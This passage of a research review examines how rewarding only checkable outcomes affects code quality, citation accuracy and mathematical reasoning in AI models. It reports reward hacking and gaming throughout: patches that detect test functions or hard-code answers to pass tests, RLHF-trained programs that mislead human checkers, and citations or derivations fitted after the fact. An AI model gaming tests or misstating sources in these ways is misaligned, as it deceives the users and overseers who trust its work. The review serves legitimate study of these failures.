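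Several generations of models have appeared since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kadam measured thirteen current models and found that maintainability and security rise with capability, while efficiency does not. This doesn't look like steady displacement of unchecked qualities, but the models differ in many ways besides the rewards used to train them. On a benchmark of security in real projects, the leading models still wrote working but insecure code on about four tasks in ten.

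Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presents a benchmark in which more than twenty open-source developers set tasks and criteria for merging. The criteria include correctness, the quality of the tests, style, and whether the patch changes only what it should. According to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, the top score on the hardest subset was 13.4 per cent when the benchmark appeared in June 2026. Cognition sells its own coding agent. Its benchmark doesn't replicate METR's study, and the tasks are much harder. It's also unclear from a low overall score whether the code was badly written or didn't work.

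### Tests that accept wrong code, and tests that reject right code

METR's maintainers found verifier errors while reviewing patches for other faults too. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for them directly. He asked Claude models to write patches that would pass a task's tests without solving the issue. He then ran each passing patch and the original human fix on the same set of inputs, and counted the task as hackable if their results differed on any input.

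| Model writing the patches | Hackable tasks, out of 49 | Tasks with a difference on an input that the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the human fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the human fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is a stricter measure, because a patch can differ from the human fix on some obscure input and still be a valid solution. But some patches were plainly shortcuts. One behaved differently when it detected that either of two particular test functions was running. Another applied security settings only to the file names in the test.

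Comparing the patches with the human fix changed the results considerably. Rajan had reported in an earlier version of the audit that 28.6 per cent of the tasks were hackable, but on three of those tasks, the only "wrong" patches that passed were the correct fix. Rajan had asked for patches that did not solve the issue. Even so, when Claude Sonnet 5.5 could not see any of the human fix, 31 per cent of its passing patches reproduced it, perhaps because the easiest way to pass the tests for a small bug is to fix it.

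The stronger model found wrong patches on more than twice as many tasks. This fits the idea that capability makes faking easier, but it doesn't locate a faking threshold, because Rajan did not compare how hard it is to fake a fix with how hard it is to write one. He also told the models to cheat, so he did not measure how often they submit wrong patches on their own.

Rajan examined 873 attempts from the data used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Its developers had kept attempts that passed the tests, so the tests determined what the model learned to imitate. In 19.4 per cent of the attempts, the code gave a different answer from the human fix on a case that the issue described. Many of these differences were harmless, such as a change in ordering, and a language model reviewing the attempts judged 6.9 per cent of them to be wrong fixes. One wrong fix checked for the random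 numbers that the test would generate and looked up the answers in a table.

Rajan also examined 1,344 passing patches by leading models on DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark, and confirmed that 12 (0.9 per cent) were wrong, which he regards as a lower bound. The evidence suggests that wrong patches are much rarer in ordinary use than the tests would allow. However, language models made all of these judgements about training data and leaderboard patches, and no person labelled the cases.

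Tests can also reject correct work. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that OpenAI had recommended. An automatic filter flagged 286 of its 731 tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, while software engineers, in groups of five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

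Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so a working solution could fail because it was built differently. Others checked too little and let incomplete work pass. This second fault was the one the engineers chose most often for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 per cent in the agents' review. If developers train a model on tests that are too strict, it may get more reward by guessing what the tests require than by solving the problem well.

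Tightening a loose test can easily make it too strict. When Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the wrong patches, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result rejected the original human fix. Human repairs leave problems too. SWE-Bench Pro's maintainers spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of its tasks, but when Rajan sampled 100 tasks from the repaired benchmark, he still found wrong patches that passed on 23 of them.

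### What does training on tests do?

An older experiment comes closest to measuring readability before and after training on tests. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) began with a small model that had learned to imitate human solutions to programming problems. Each problem had 34 tests on average, but they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest, because they had noticed that people judging programs tend to write only two or three simple tests.

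Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The share of programs they approved was 14.3 percentage points higher after the model was trained, although the programs were hardly more correct. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong programs the students approved rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent.

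The wrong programs also became harder to read, which made their faked correctness harder to detect. They had fewer helper functions, which divide a program into smaller named parts, and more complicated control flow. The students had more trouble following the logic and relied more on their own tests, which many of the wrong programs passed.

The loose tests seem to have mattered a lot. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The published readability measurements cover only incorrect programs. Since the model began by imitating human code, its style might also have drifted under any training that didn't reward readability.

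Later experiments have tested how much better tests help. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes training two copies of a model on the same 4,889 tasks, all of which originally had tests that shortcuts could pass. One copy trained with those tests and the other with strengthened versions. The copy with stronger tests scored higher at every stage compared. It scored 59.1 after 200 training steps, while the other copy had not scored above 55.5 by step 350.

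Rajan cites another experiment, on short programming exercises, in which leaky tests made a difference of only 0.20 points on new problems. The tasks may explain part of the disagreement, since *Arctic-SWE* uses tests chosen for their known weaknesses. Both experiments concern whether the code works, so neither shows whether a model trained on better tests writes code that is easier to maintain.

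Such weaknesses are common. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes to its task collections during one large training run. Some tasks had revealed the names of hidden tests, and others had left the correct solution in the project's files. A model that finds that solution can earn the reward without learning to solve the problem.

Researchers could measure how rewarding a model for passing tests affects maintainability by training copies of a current model with and without those rewards, then asking programmers to modify the code each copy writes. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Kadam's review suggests why such evidence is scarce, since only 70 of its 628 studies measured any quality beyond the one they were trying to improve. These qualities are also hard to measure. In Kadam's own experiments, when models revised their code using feedback from an automatic style checker,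 the checker reported fewer faults, but a language model judge rated the code lower.

### Evidence from working teams

Records from companies and open-source projects show what happens to code after it passes its tests. They can show whether AI-written code causes obvious problems, though not how much of the effect is due to training on tests.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged changes per engineer. Records of 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes showed that output per active developer had roughly doubled by April 2026, when about 90 per cent of the changes carried a label crediting AI.

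Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to game the company's measure of success, the number of merged changes. The median change grew from 35 to 61 lines, and output rose when individual developers began using AI rather than when the company announced the target. Quality did not obviously collapse either. The share of proposed changes that were merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, and the share that reversed earlier work declined slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

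But the company was also checking less of the code by hand. The share of changes with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review took over much of the work. The steady merge rate is weaker evidence of quality if the standard for merging changed, as it may have, and unreadable code can stay in use for years without anyone reverting it. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability, so the results rule out a sudden drop in quality but not a gradual one.

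Patches can also be merged despite faults in how the code behaves. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches in which coding agents had tried to make software faster. Nine made the software slower or no significantly faster on the main task, and nearly half changed its behaviour on inputs that their tests never reached.

Studies that look at the code itself disagree about maintainability. One, described by Kadam, examined open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI programming tool. The projects gained speed for a while, but code complexity and warnings from automatic code checkers rose and stayed high. A controlled experiment by Borg and others, cited by He and colleagues, found no maintainability penalty when developers extended code that people had written with AI assistance.

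The result may be different when AI agents work on their own code without a person shaping it. In SlopCodeBench, another benchmark that Kadam discusses, agents repeatedly extend their own solutions. In most cases, their code became more repetitive and less well structured. Agents instructed to write good code started with cleaner code, but it deteriorated just as quickly.

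## What happens to citations when only the existence of the source is checked?

AI systems that can search the web now cite mostly real pages, but auditors keep finding that many of those pages don't support the sentences that cite them. Models may have learned to cite pages that exist, which is easy to check, but not to report their contents accurately, which takes more work to check. The evidence doesn't establish this, because no study seems to have tracked invented and misstated sources together over several years.

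### Five questions about one citation

Suppose the gas report contains the sentence "A similar subsidy in a neighbouring region cut household gas use by 14 per cent" and cites a 2021 study by Marlow. (Both are made up.) The analyst could ask five questions about the citation, ordered roughly by how much work each takes to answer.

| Question | How she could find out | How the citation could fail |
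|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look it up in a library catalogue | Marlow never wrote such a study |
| Is it on the subject? | Read the abstract | The study is about boilers in offices |
| Does it support the sentence? | Find the figure and what it applies to | The 14 per cent covers only homes that also got new insulation |
| Does the report omit what the source says against the sentence? | Read the whole study | Marlow warns that the saving disappeared in the second winter |
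| Did the system draw on the source at all? | Run experiments on the system | The model wrote the sentence first and then looked for a study to match |

The third question is whether the source supports the claim, which is separate from whether the claim is true. Some other study might confirm the 14 per cent, but Marlow's would still be the wrong one to cite. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, distinguishes support from truth. Its instructions forbid the judge model from using other sources to repair a bad citation and require it to preserve every condition, date and denominator. A source that supports only one component of a claim counts as partial support.

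Reading the report can't answer the fifth question, whether the model relied on the source it cites, because it could have written the same report either way. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then finds a document containing that fact and cites it. The citation is correct, but the answer didn't depend on the document. This is called *post-rationalization*.

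It may not matter for one true sentence, but it matters more if the analyst treats the report's twenty citations as the evidence behind its conclusion, because a model that starts with a conclusion and then looks for studies to support it is likely to miss the ones that contradict it.

### How often does a real source fail to support the claim?

In an early audit, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) put 1,200 medical questions to five systems in January 2024. They used GPT-4 to split each answer into statements and check each statement against every source the answer cited. For models without web access, only 40 to 70 per cent of the links worked. GPT-4 with web search did not invent links, but its sources did not support about 30 per cent of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

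Three doctors also judged 284 pairs of statements and sources, and GPT-4's verdicts matched their majority view on 88 per cent of them. The scoring was generous, since a statement passed if any source in the answer supported it, even one the model had cited for something else.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024) tested three commercial legal research tools on about 200 questions. It counted an answer as a hallucination if the answer made a false claim or cited a source that did not support its claim. One vendor, LexisNexis, had promised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", but this was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, the LexisNexis tool cited a real case that another judge had decided. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented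 cases, because a lawyer has to open and read the case to notice anything wrong.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a later paper on legal AI, puts the tools' hallucination rate at 17 to 33 per cent of queries. That range includes false answers as well as bad citations, so it overstates how often the tools misrepresented a source. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) cites the same study for "fabricated citations in 17–33% of responses". The study exists and is on the subject, but it doesn't support that claim, so a reader who checked only that it was real would miss the error.

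The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes the largest audit with human judges, in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers about news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems in 31 per cent of answers and major inaccuracies in 20 per cent, according to The Sofia Globe's *Study: AI assistants misrepresent news content 45% of the time*. The sourcing figure combines missing attributions with misleading and incorrect ones, so it doesn't show how often the assistants misstated a source.

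*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026) comes closest to separating the first three questions. The researchers, at the accounting firm PwC, had 14 models write cited reports in response to 130 queries. Software tested whether each link worked, and a judge model then decided whether the page was on the subject and whether it supported the specific facts. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 94 to 100 per cent of links worked and 81 to 96 per cent of citations were on the subject, but the cited page supported the facts in only 39 to 77 per cent of checks.

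Onweller and colleagues scored citations strictly. A citation at the end of a passage had to support every earlier sentence that lacked its own citation, and a claim failed if the judge was uncertain. Some failures may therefore be sentences the citation was not meant to cover. The researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its decisions.

There seems to be no comparable error rate for omissions. *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (2026) presents software for checking both whether a citation supports an answer's words and whether the answer preserves a material relationship, but acknowledges that estimating how often omissions occur would require independent human labels. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should also examine the authorities a legal answer leaves out. This is harder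 than checking the citations an answer includes, because the evaluator has to know what else it should have mentioned.

### Did misread sources replace invented ones?

Invented references probably became less common once models could search. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, cite a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 invented 55 per cent of its scholarly references and GPT-4 invented 18 per cent. In their own audit, published in April 2026, they tested links from ten systems, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Between 3 and 13 per cent of the links were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, so the pages had probably never existed. The comparison is loose because one study counted scholarly references and the other web links.

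Other evidence on invented citations is less encouraging. Without internet access, GPT-5, released in 2025, fabricated or muddled half as many citations as GPT-4o but still got 39 per cent wrong, according to Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less Than Previous Models Do*. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that rates of invented citations across ten models ranged from 11.4 per cent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. *Commit or Abstain?* notes that invented citations did not decline consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models.

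Automatic link checking can remove most dead links. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of broken links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For another 10 to 20 per cent of links, the tool could not tell whether the page existed, often because the site blocked the tool.

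This experiment added the kind of check that might cause relocation. But Rao and colleagues set out to measure whether sources exist, and left it to other researchers to measure whether those sources support the claims. A model that detects a dead link might replace it with a page that supports its claim, or with any live page on the subject. Grading the answers for support with and without the tool would show which happened more often.

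The figures for how often citations support the text don't form a trend, and the three audits that produced them used different questions and standards. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) quotes a 2023 audit of four search engines, in which 74.5 per cent of citations supported their sentence. Wu and colleagues found that about 70 per cent of statements were supported for GPT-4 with search in 2024, and Onweller and colleagues reported a range of 39 to 77 per cent for 2026. The broadcasters' study, however, repeated earlier work by the BBC and found some improvement.

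Onweller and colleagues' results also allow a comparison of successive models under the same test.

| Earlier and later model | Links that worked | Citations on the subject | Factual support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 98.3%, 100.0% | 92.3%, 93.7% | 58.8%, 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | 98.9%, 99.2% | 88.3%, 89.8% | 51.8%, 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 98.7%, 97.2% | 95.7%, 83.9% | 76.8%, 54.2% |

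Support fell in two of the three pairs and rose in the third, while the share of working links stayed near its maximum. GPT-5.4 fits the idea of relocation best, because its links improved slightly as its support got worse. But three pairs are too few to establish a pattern, and nobody outside the companies knows how much these models' training rewarded working links.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces errors through research systems in which several AI agents gather material and another, the orchestrator, assembles the report. In the two systems built on stronger models, the main failure shifted from hallucination by the gathering agents to citation errors by the orchestrator. This shift could occur if the systems hallucinated less but made citation errors as often as before, so it remains unproven whether checking that sources exist has increased misstatement of what they say.

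### What happens when training rewards citations?

A model can learn to cite while its training rewards only correct answers. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether such training changes the answer to the fifth question, whether the system drew on its source. They compared a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it using RLVR.

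Each model answered questions from the same five passages and ended every sentence with one citation. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words from a cited sentence into a passage the model had not cited for it, and asked the question again. In one case, the base model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After Khan and Bhuyan added the four words to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

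The base model's citations moved to the altered passage in 9 to 15 per cent of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3 per cent on a set based on other web text. The three agents had similar rates, and the only statistically clear difference was that one agent, R-Search, did 3 percentage points worse on the web set. The experiment would probably have detected a change of 7 points or more, so a large effect in either direction is unlikely. Rewarding answers seems to have had little effect on this unchecked quality, as in the case where two kinds of effort are independent.

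The result has limits. The agents had learned to run their own searches, but Khan and Bhuyan turned search off so that every model saw the same evidence. They also had no comparison model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning. And the altered passage contained words from the answer, so a model that cited it may have been following the instruction to use the passages provided.

Other developers reward the citations themselves. Shao and colleagues designed a citation reward for DR Tulu that gives a claim full, half or no credit depending on how well the cited passages support it. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a similar reward, in which the judge is instructed to call a statement fully supported if "most information" in it comes from the cited passage. The sentence about Marlow's study could pass this test without mentioning insulation. The citation formula also has no term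 for omitted warnings.

Some designs prevent a model from inventing sources by making it choose from papers it has retrieved. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a small model to find the paper that a published author cited at a given point in a text, and the model can choose only from papers it has retrieved through Semantic Scholar, an index of academic work. The model is rewarded for matching the author's choice, so if the author misread the paper and cited it wrongly, the model is rewarded for repeating the mistake.

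Rewarding support can also encourage padding, because adding more sources makes it more likely that one of them fits. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a reward that deducts points for irrelevant citations, so that an agent cannot gain by citing every document it retrieved. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), on training models to review papers, typically limits a review to between two and five distinct references and penalizes too many citations per source. In at least one experiment, models have padded their lists of cited reasons. However, a model that may cite only five studies could easily drop the one that disagrees with its conclusion.

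Rewarding models for citing retrieved sources might even lead them to invent more references when they have no search tool. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares pairs of earlier and later models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, and finds that the later ones cite far more. In every pair, the later model also invented more references per answer, even where the share of references that were invented did not grow. Developers may have rewarded the later models for citing what they retrieved, and the habit may persist without search. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, since the models also differ in size, data and other training.

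Improving how well sources support a report's claims doesn't have to make the rest of the report worse. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, changes aimed at the components responsible for errors raised the share of supported claims by 5 points and citation precision by 3 to 7 points, without lowering the quality of the output. A direct test of rewards is missing. Developers would train copies of one model with either no citation reward, a reward for citing sources that exist, or a reward for citing sources that support the claims, then compare the copies' support, omissions and number of citations to see what each reward changes.

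### Is misreading a form of gaming?

A citation that doesn't support its sentence misleads the reader, but the cause may be an ordinary mistake, because it is difficult to read many documents and keep track of who found what. Onweller and colleagues raised the number of times two models could use their search tools from 2 to 150. Factual support fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, while more than 92 per cent of links still worked and led to relevant pages.

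Each model's training stayed the same throughout, so a change in rewards cannot explain the decline. Onweller and colleagues attribute it to information overload. Training could still have shaped how the models respond to overload, for example by making them more likely to attach a plausible source than to leave a claim uncited.

A model can also appear to evade a check that it is unable to pass. Rao and colleagues found that a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing links that the checking tool had already flagged, through as many as 14 rounds of correction. Repeating those links had no benefit, and larger models given the same tool fixed nearly all their links.

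The most direct way to separate the explanations would be to train copies of the model with and without a reward for citing sources that exist. If the rewarded copies misstated sources more often, that would identify the reward as the cause. A simpler test is to show a model one of its own sentences beside the cited source and ask whether the source supports it. If the model notices the mismatch, it had the ability to avoid the error, and neglect becomes more likely. If it repeats the misreading, ordinary error is the better explanation.

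The direction of the mistakes would also be useful evidence. A model that reads carelessly should sometimes understate a finding, while one that has learned to make its claims look well supported should mostly exaggerate. This evidence would be weaker, because a model could have picked up a tendency to exaggerate from its pretraining text.

All of these tests need a reliable way to judge whether a source supports the claim it is cited for. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a study of legal citations, cites a benchmark in which even AI checkers that could take several steps did worst on wrong page references and misrepresented content. An automatic judge may therefore miss the errors researchers are trying to count, so they would need people to read at least a sample of the sources.

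## What happens to the reasoning when only the final answer is checked?

In mathematics, rewarding a model only for right answers seems to make its reasoning sounder, because sound steps are the most likely way to reach a right answer. But many right answers still rest on invalid steps. On some simpler tasks, the chain of thought a model writes before its answer ends up having almost no effect on that answer.

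### Three ways to the same answer

Suppose a model has to write 16/64 in lowest terms. The answer in the key is 1/4, and the model gets a reward of 1 for matching it and 0 otherwise.

| Attempt | Written working | Source of the answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid derivation | Both numbers divide by 16, which leaves 1/4. | The division | 1 |
| Lucky error | Both numbers contain a 6. Cancelling the sixes leaves 1/4. | A false rule that happens to work here | 1 |
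| Fitted derivation | Subtracting 12 from both numbers leaves 4/52, which is 1/4 in lowest terms. | Memory | 1 |

The last line of the fitted derivation is false, since 4/52 is 1/13. The model already had 1/4 and wrote some arithmetic that seemed to lead there. All three attempts earn the same reward, so training encourages all three equally.

Training on varied problems should discourage the lucky error, because the same method will give wrong answers elsewhere. For example, cancelling the sixes in 26/63 gives 2/3, which is wrong because 26/63 is already in lowest terms. But if the model has correctly memorized a problem, the answer it recalls will be right, so an answer check will never discourage it from writing a derivation to fit that answer.

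A derivation fitted to a known answer can also be valid. A model that has memorized the answer 1/4 might still write out the division by 16, and a teacher would find no error in the derivation. As with citations, only experiments on the model can show whether its answer depended on what it wrote.

### How often do right answers rest on bad steps?

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, by rewarding it only for correct final answers. Four PhD students with mathematical training then read its solutions to problems from four benchmarks, mostly competition mathematics. Of 403 solutions with correct answers, 152 (38 per cent) relied on flawed reasoning.

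Mang and colleagues sort the flaws into six kinds:

| Kind of flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Inductive overgeneralization | Tests a pattern for n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares it true for every n |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks only for the size of x |
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters |
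| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 |
| Miracle steps | Writes several confused lines, then suddenly states the right answer |

Some of these flaws are much worse than others. Dividing by x without checking that x is nonzero can be repaired with one extra line, but a miracle step has no derivation to repair. Neglected preconditions were the most common flaw, with 34 cases, while miracle steps accounted for 21.

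Mang and colleagues investigated where miracle steps come from by having the model answer without any working and collecting its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83 per cent of the problems with miracle steps and 63 per cent of those with other flaws. This is unlikely to be chance, because answers in one of the competitions can be any whole number from 0 to 999. The model may have seen the problems and their answers before.

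Still, 64 guesses is a lot. For a problem whose answer was 809, the guesses also included 807, 808 and 810, which looks more like estimation than memory. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for memorization is only correlational.

Leading models of 2025 made similar mistakes on 32 problems chosen because the small model's reasoning had been flawed every time it reached the right answer. The annotators found flawed reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates don't apply to mathematics in general, because the problems were selected to invite such errors. The figure for o4-mini may be too high, since the model often abbreviated its working.

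### What did rewarding the steps change?

Mang and colleagues then replaced the answer reward with a rubric reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem, and a small model learned to score solutions against it. They trained another copy of Qwen3-4B on these scores.

The rubric-trained copy produced 50 miracle steps, 71 per cent fewer than the answer-trained copy's 175. Neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute this increase to longer derivations, which leave more room for small slips.

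These counts leave out solutions that Gemini gave full marks, so they exclude the flaws that its rubrics were least able to catch. The human annotators found a smaller change. Of the 457 solutions in which the rubric-trained copy reached the right answer, they judged 153 to be flawed, or 33 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for the other copy. In their sample, the rubric reward added 53 sound solutions and left the number of flawed ones almost unchanged. Miracle steps could still have become less common if milder flaws replaced them.

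Each copy also had 1,024 attempts at each problem from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition. The answer-trained copy produced at least one correct and sound solution for 26.7 per cent of the problems, compared with 62.6 per cent for the rubric-trained copy. Gemini judged soundness and had also written the training rubrics, so it might have favoured the copy trained on them. Mang and colleagues compared its verdicts with the annotators' and found no such bias. But Gemini was too strict with both copies, rejecting 93 of the 555 solutions that the annotators considered sound.

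Trained proof graders and machine-checked proofs are other ways to examine the steps. The comparison between two rewards doesn't show whether the answer reward made the reasoning worse. That requires looking at a model before and after training.

### Why might an answer reward improve reasoning?

The main case for answer rewards comes from Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. (This is a different Wen from the one who studied programs that mislead their readers.)

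Pass@K is a common measure of the chance that at least one of a model's K attempts is right. A model trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually beats the original model on a single attempt, but the original often catches up when both get enough attempts. Some researchers concluded that RLVR teaches no new reasoning and only helps a model find in fewer attempts the solutions it could already produce.

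Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the original model's successes were lucky. In one problem, it wrongly assumed that a rhombus was a square, put the centre in the wrong place and still arrived at the correct answer, 480. They therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct.

They also offer a mathematical argument that answer rewards favour sound reasoning. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning. Let α be the chance that a sound attempt reaches the right answer, and β the chance that an unsound one does. The average reward is then

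μ = pα + (1 − p)β.

If σ is the spread of the rewards in a large group, the average scores under Group Relative Policy Optimization are

- (1 − p)(α − β) / σ for sound attempts
- −p(α − β) / σ for unsound attempts.

If α is greater than β, the average sound attempt gets a positive score and the average unsound attempt a negative one. Wen and colleagues conclude that training makes sound reasoning more common, even though the reward doesn't depend on it directly. They call the assumption that α is greater than β "logical coherence" and think it usually holds because models learn logical habits from pretraining text. Sound reasoning and right answers would then be complements.

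Suppose 30 per cent of attempts are sound, and that sound attempts are right 90 per cent of the time and unsound ones 20 per cent. The average reward is 0.41 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. After subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, sound attempts score about 1.0 on average and unsound ones about −0.4.

In the same example, about a third of the right answers come from unsound attempts. Each of these scores about 1.2, the same as a sound attempt with the right answer. Unsound attempts score badly on average only because most of them reach the wrong answer. A derivation built around a memorized answer rarely does. If such derivations were a small share of the unsound attempts and were right 95 per cent of the time, they would score about 1.1 on average, slightly more than the sound attempts.

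So the theorem can be true of unsound reasoning as a whole while training encourages one particular kind. Wen and colleagues accept that their assumption can fail, and that training may then reinforce mistaken habits that happen to produce right answers.

### Did the reasoning improve in practice?

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after RLVR. A smaller model from DeepSeek judged each chain of thought three times.

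On the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, the trained model kept a clear lead on CoT-Pass@K even at 1,024 attempts. The lead was largest on the 2025 exam, which came out after the original model's training data ended, so neither model is likely to have memorized the answers. On two easier benchmarks, the lead was much less apparent because the original model could already solve the problems within a few tries. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics problems and less rigid answer formats.

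Wen and colleagues also ran their own training and measured what share of the right answers had sound reasoning. This share rose from the earliest steps, on both easy and hard problems. But after 180 steps, when the model was getting most easy training problems right nearly every time, a substantial fraction of its solutions still had flaws. On hard problems, right answers increased faster than the share of them with sound reasoning.

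The weakest part of this evidence is its reliance on an AI judge. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand, but their case studies focus on flawed solutions from the original model. These show that the judge can catch crude errors, but they provide less evidence about whether it misses subtler ones in the trained model's work. Missing those errors would exaggerate the improvement.

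### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

Judging whether steps are valid does not show whether the model used them. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) proposes two more direct measures of the link between reasoning and answer.

*Causal importance* measures how much the answer depends on the reasoning. Suppose a model writes T tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning before its answer. The researchers cut the reasoning off after k tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability pₖ that it gives the same answer as before. They compare this with p_T, the probability after the full reasoning, and average the differences:

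causal importance = (1/T) · Σ JS(pₖ, p_T), for k from 1 to T.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model gives 1/4 the same probability before its working as after it, causal importance is 0. If that probability is 0.05 throughout the first half of the working and 0.95 throughout the second, causal importance is about 0.36, with base-2 logarithms.

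*Sufficiency* measures whether the reasoning contains enough information to recover the answer. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out from what remains, once with the original question and once without it. Sufficiency is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. Reasoning such as "simplify the fraction" would fail because it doesn't identify the fraction.

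Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks, including matrix puzzles, small sudokus, counting problems and geometry. The causal importance of the reasoning fell on 19 tasks and its sufficiency fell on 17. Since neither measure fell on most tasks, the result is better described as a failure to improve reliably than as a general decline. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. Where accuracy rose by less, sufficiency fell on 63 per cent of tasks.

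Yu and colleagues also trained other copies of the model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these copies scored about 5 points higher on average than the ones that reasoned. On the remaining tasks, the copies that reasoned scored about 18 points higher. This suggests that the model stopped relying on its reasoning mainly where it could learn to answer without it.

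The reasoning often looks more neglected than faked, as expected when the reward ignores everything before the answer. On one sudoku, the model restated the rules and said it would deduce the missing numbers, then gave its answer without deducing any. On another number puzzle, a Llama model wrote only "reasoning process here", a phrase it copied from its instructions.

All the models were small, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model ended with higher sufficiency on more tasks, and its sufficiency generally rose during training. Larger models might depend more on their reasoning, or they might be able to solve more puzzles without it.

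### What did rewarding causal importance and sufficiency change?

Yu and colleagues next added one of the two measures to the answer reward. Training on either measure generally raised the other as well, while accuracy stayed about the same. The models wrote more intermediate steps and explicit calculations, but their vocabulary became less varied. A model might have raised its sufficiency by repeating the question in its reasoning, so the researchers also computed a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, and it rose too.

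The new steps did not always make sense, since an answer can depend heavily on steps that are nonsense. One problem was to find the minimum number of swaps that would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. The copy rewarded for causal importance filled two lists with unexplained numbers and answered 557. The copy rewarded for sufficiency concluded that the minimum was −1.

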